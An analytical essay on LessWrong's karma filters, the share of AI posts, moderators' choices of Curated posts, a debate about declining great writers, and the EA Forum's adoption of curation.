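In 2022 the filters added or subtracted a fixed amount of karma. A bonus of 20 points triples the karma of a post that has 10 but barely changes a post that has 200, so it mainly helps obscure posts. One commenter proposed multiplying the karma instead, which would help popular and obscure posts in the same proportion. Another pointed out that multiplying a negative score pushes it further down, so a post at −1 on five of your favorite topics would vanish. Leaving negative scores alone would prevent this. Very large fixed bonuses also cause problems. If someone who wants to see only alignment posts gives each one 1,000 extra points, a post with 10 karma and a post with 200 will look almost equally good, and their order will depend almost entirely on age.

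### How much of LessWrong is about AI now

Raemon's figures are four years old, and a comparable count for 2025 or 2026 is hard to find. Small samples suggest that most ordinary posts are still about AI. Of six posts from 13 September 2025 in a listing by LessWrong (2025), four were about AI, and the other two were about the Dutch four-day week and a collection of rituals for rationalists. All six posts in a similar listing for 24 October (LessWrong, 2025) were about AI, but that day may have been unusual, because at least two of them were reactions to a new public statement against building superintelligence.

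AI was also the main subject of the podcast episodes that LessWrong (2026) released between 16 and 22 November 2026. Six of the eleven episodes were about AI, and three more touched on it.

The most popular posts are more mixed in subject. LessWrong (2026) lists fifty of the highest-scoring posts of the year up to late May. Judging by their titles, 17 are clearly about AI and perhaps a dozen more could be, such as Yudkowsky's "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction", so the share could be anywhere from a third to a little over half. The top post, with 774 points, is "My journey to the microwave alternate timeline". Others near the top are about polypropylene, measles in Canada and illnesses that children catch at daycare.

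This is slightly at odds with *Rats just wanna have fun*, in which DirectedEvolution (2026) used an AI coding tool to look for patterns across LessWrong's posts. DirectedEvolution found that voters had moved away from dense technical subjects, philosophy, statistics and study advice, and now gave more karma to posts on AI, risks of human extinction, and health. But the analysis also found that topic and style explained only a little of the variation in karma, while the author's identity explained quite a bit more. When writers broke out of a long run of low scores, they usually did it with something funny, personal or concrete. So AI posts can get more karma on average than they used to, even though a good story about microwaves still gets more than nearly all of them.

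### Whether moderators lean against the tide

Bloom sometimes chooses posts to influence what readers think about. When he chose the post on probability updating over the news, he wanted people to keep thinking about "larger, more general, more persistent, and foundational questions". He added that there should be room for fun, and he was pleased that the post engaged seriously with other people's work.

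Bloom's choice of an essay on writing fits the same pattern. He suggested, half wistfully, that if people thought, wrote and read enough, "we might become an adequate civilization". The post on drone warfare is less of an escape from AI, since in his notice Bloom soon turned to the new technology that AI might invent. Someone as worried about AI as he is can still find a post on another subject useful mainly for thinking about AI.

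LessWrong doesn't seem to publish a count of Curated posts by topic. Seven posts from 2025 and 2026 are easy to identify, either because Bloom or Raemon wrote a notice or because the post carries the Curated label:

| Post | Curated by | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| "AI 2027" | Raemon | AI |
| Neel's post on judging strategic advice | Raemon | Borderline |
| Why sentences have got shorter | Not known | History and writing |
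| Report on the Hugging Face incident | Bloom | AI |
| Drone warfare | Bloom | Military technology |
| The craft of writing | Bloom | Writing |
| Problems with simple probability updating | Bloom | Rationality |

Two of the seven posts are clearly about AI. Another is borderline because it discusses whose opinions on strategy deserve trust, a question that matters a lot in AI safety but could come up in any field. Panickssery's *Why Have Sentence Lengths Decreased?* (2025), which cites average sentence lengths of 49 words for Chaucer and 20 for Dickens, is unrelated to AI.

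Seven posts are far too few to represent the roughly 200 that moderators would have curated over the two years at two or three a week. Four of the seven also come from one moderator during a period when he said he wanted a break from the news. Still, the sample includes noticeably less about AI than the daily listings do, as you would expect if moderators were favoring posts on other subjects.

Moderators may not be limiting AI posts on purpose. A lot of AI writing responds to a new model, a new paper or something a company did last week, and the preference for posts of lasting interest would rule out much of it regardless of how anyone felt about AI. Moderators who do want fewer AI posts on the Curated list still have to find good posts to put there. Raemon wrote in 2022 that the rationality posts he most wanted were from people whose serious thinking had led to serious accomplishments,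 and that those people were increasingly working on AI. He thought a lot of the other rationality writing was ungrounded, and he didn't want mediocre rationality content to flood the site.

### Ben Pace's graph of curated writers

In November 2026 Ben Pace of the Lightcone staff published "Notes on the decline of LessWrong's great writers", in which he argued that the great writers of the past were better than today's. His evidence was a single graph of the writers whose posts moderators had curated, by the year each signed up. Since he offered it as a sign of decline, it presumably shows fewer curated writers among people who joined recently.

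Pace then replied to himself in "Contra Pace on the Decline of Great Writing on LessWrong", which LessWrong also released as a podcast episode. He made fun of his first post for treating one graph as "proof of the decline of Western civilization", but he also objected seriously that a post in the top 5 percent is now much less likely to be curated than it used to be. The number of posts, votes and users has grown, and the number of stars has probably not kept up.

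Suppose moderators curate 150 posts a year. If users publish 3,000 posts in the first year, the top 5 percent is 150 posts, and moderators could curate all of them. If users publish 9,000 in the second year, the top 5 percent is 450 posts, and moderators could curate at most a third of them. A newcomer in the second year could be as good as a newcomer in the first and have a third of the chance of appearing on the graph.

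Recent joiners have also had less time to earn a star. Someone who signed up in 2012 could have earned one in any year since the site's relaunch, while someone who signed up in 2025 has had two years at most, and many people read for a long time before they post. A fairer graph would include only people who joined after the relaunch and count how many of each year's joiners got a Curated post within, say, two years of signing up. It would also need to account for the growing competition.

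The moderators' taste may also matter. One theory of the decline is that the AI boom brought in people who care about AI but not about rationality. If that is right, and moderators prefer posts on subjects other than AI, the graph would show fewer recent joiners even if their posts were excellent.

The writing may still have got worse. DirectedEvolution (2026), in *No comment*, accepted that it had, called the site "saturated with content about AI", and suspected several causes, including competition from Substack and AI chatbots. DirectedEvolution's own theory was that LessWrong had lost its engaged readers. On this account, top authors used to comment on each other's posts much more than they do now, and amateurs keep writing because they enjoy a lively conversation with people they want to influence. Money was a poor substitute for that conversation. People who liked DirectedEvolution's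 free posts had paid for new ones, and their disappointment with these helped end that period of writing.

If this theory is correct, it weakens one argument for curation, that a star rewards authors. An author surely welcomes thousands of extra readers, but may care more about getting a long, argumentative comment from one of the five people they most admire. The email could still help with that, because it puts the essay in front of all five at once.

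### The EA Forum as an imitator

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, share many readers and writers with LessWrong. At least one of them wanted the EA Forum to copy LessWrong's curation. While reviewing the Forum's posts on career advice, this user had found it frustrating to build on earlier work. Both sites were mainly newsfeeds, which are good for immediate discussion but bad for storing knowledge. LessWrong had partly got around this with Curated posts and with series of posts that stayed easy to find, neither of which the Forum had.

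The user first suggested that the Forum curate everything above a certain karma score, but later withdrew the idea because they decided the important thing was to gather material from across the internet. The Centre for Effective Altruism replied that it had planned collections of recommended reading since the Forum's launch, but was short of developers, and its content team had shrunk from two people to one. In the meantime, it encouraged users to publish their own reading lists.

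The Forum eventually got both curation and a weekly digest. LessWrong's example may have helped, though the Centre had already been planning something similar. The arrangement is riskier for the Centre than for LessWrong because the Centre is a leading organization in the movement it serves. Readers could easily mistake a selected post for official advice, particularly on a subject like career choice. A signed notice that includes the curator's doubts, as many of Bloom's do, makes that confusion less likely.

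### Reach and changed minds

Curated posts reach many people through the mailing list. *Open Thread Winter 2025/26*, a LessWrong page for newcomers' introductions and general chat, also recommends recent Curated posts to anyone who wants to explore the community further. Effective altruists come across LessWrong's writing in other ways too. In 2022, a weekly summary covering LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum linked to Raemon's post about AI content.

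It is much harder to show that any of these posts changed what people think, though moderators sometimes hope they will. In his notice for "AI 2027", Raemon suggested that people who expected AI to develop slowly might spend the next year or so on plans that would help if it developed fast, and return to their longer-term work if progress slowed. He conceded in a footnote that a year off could be a serious setback for someone whose plan would barely fit into ten years. If even a handful of researchers took this advice, that would matter more than thousands of opened emails, but the open rate and the karma would not measure it.

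The available evidence is mostly self-reported. Swimmer963, a user whose essay was among the November 2026 podcast episodes, had been reading LessWrong for about half a lifetime. In 2015 Swimmer963 gave up intensive care nursing, a dream job since the age of fourteen, because people the user respected had argued convincingly that the world was in trouble. That was a large change, but it happened before the present Curated system existed, and friends could have influenced the decision as much as anything on the site did.

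The 2022 surge has a similar problem. Hundreds of people seem to have started writing about AI soon after Yudkowsky's two posts, but the new AI systems came out at the same time and might have had the same effect without the posts. The surge is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that a post can move a community. The reader with severe anxiety is a clearer case of influence, though an unwanted one, because that person traced the anxiety to one of the two posts.

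Surveying subscribers wouldn't settle the matter either. If they worry about AI more than other people do, they may have done so before they subscribed. LessWrong could find out more by emailing a Curated post to a random half of the list, holding it back from the other half for a month, and then asking both halves the same questions about its subject. Some of the second group would still read the post on the homepage, so the test would understate its effect. The test would cost very little, and it would help show whether the post changed readers' minds or they already agreed with it.
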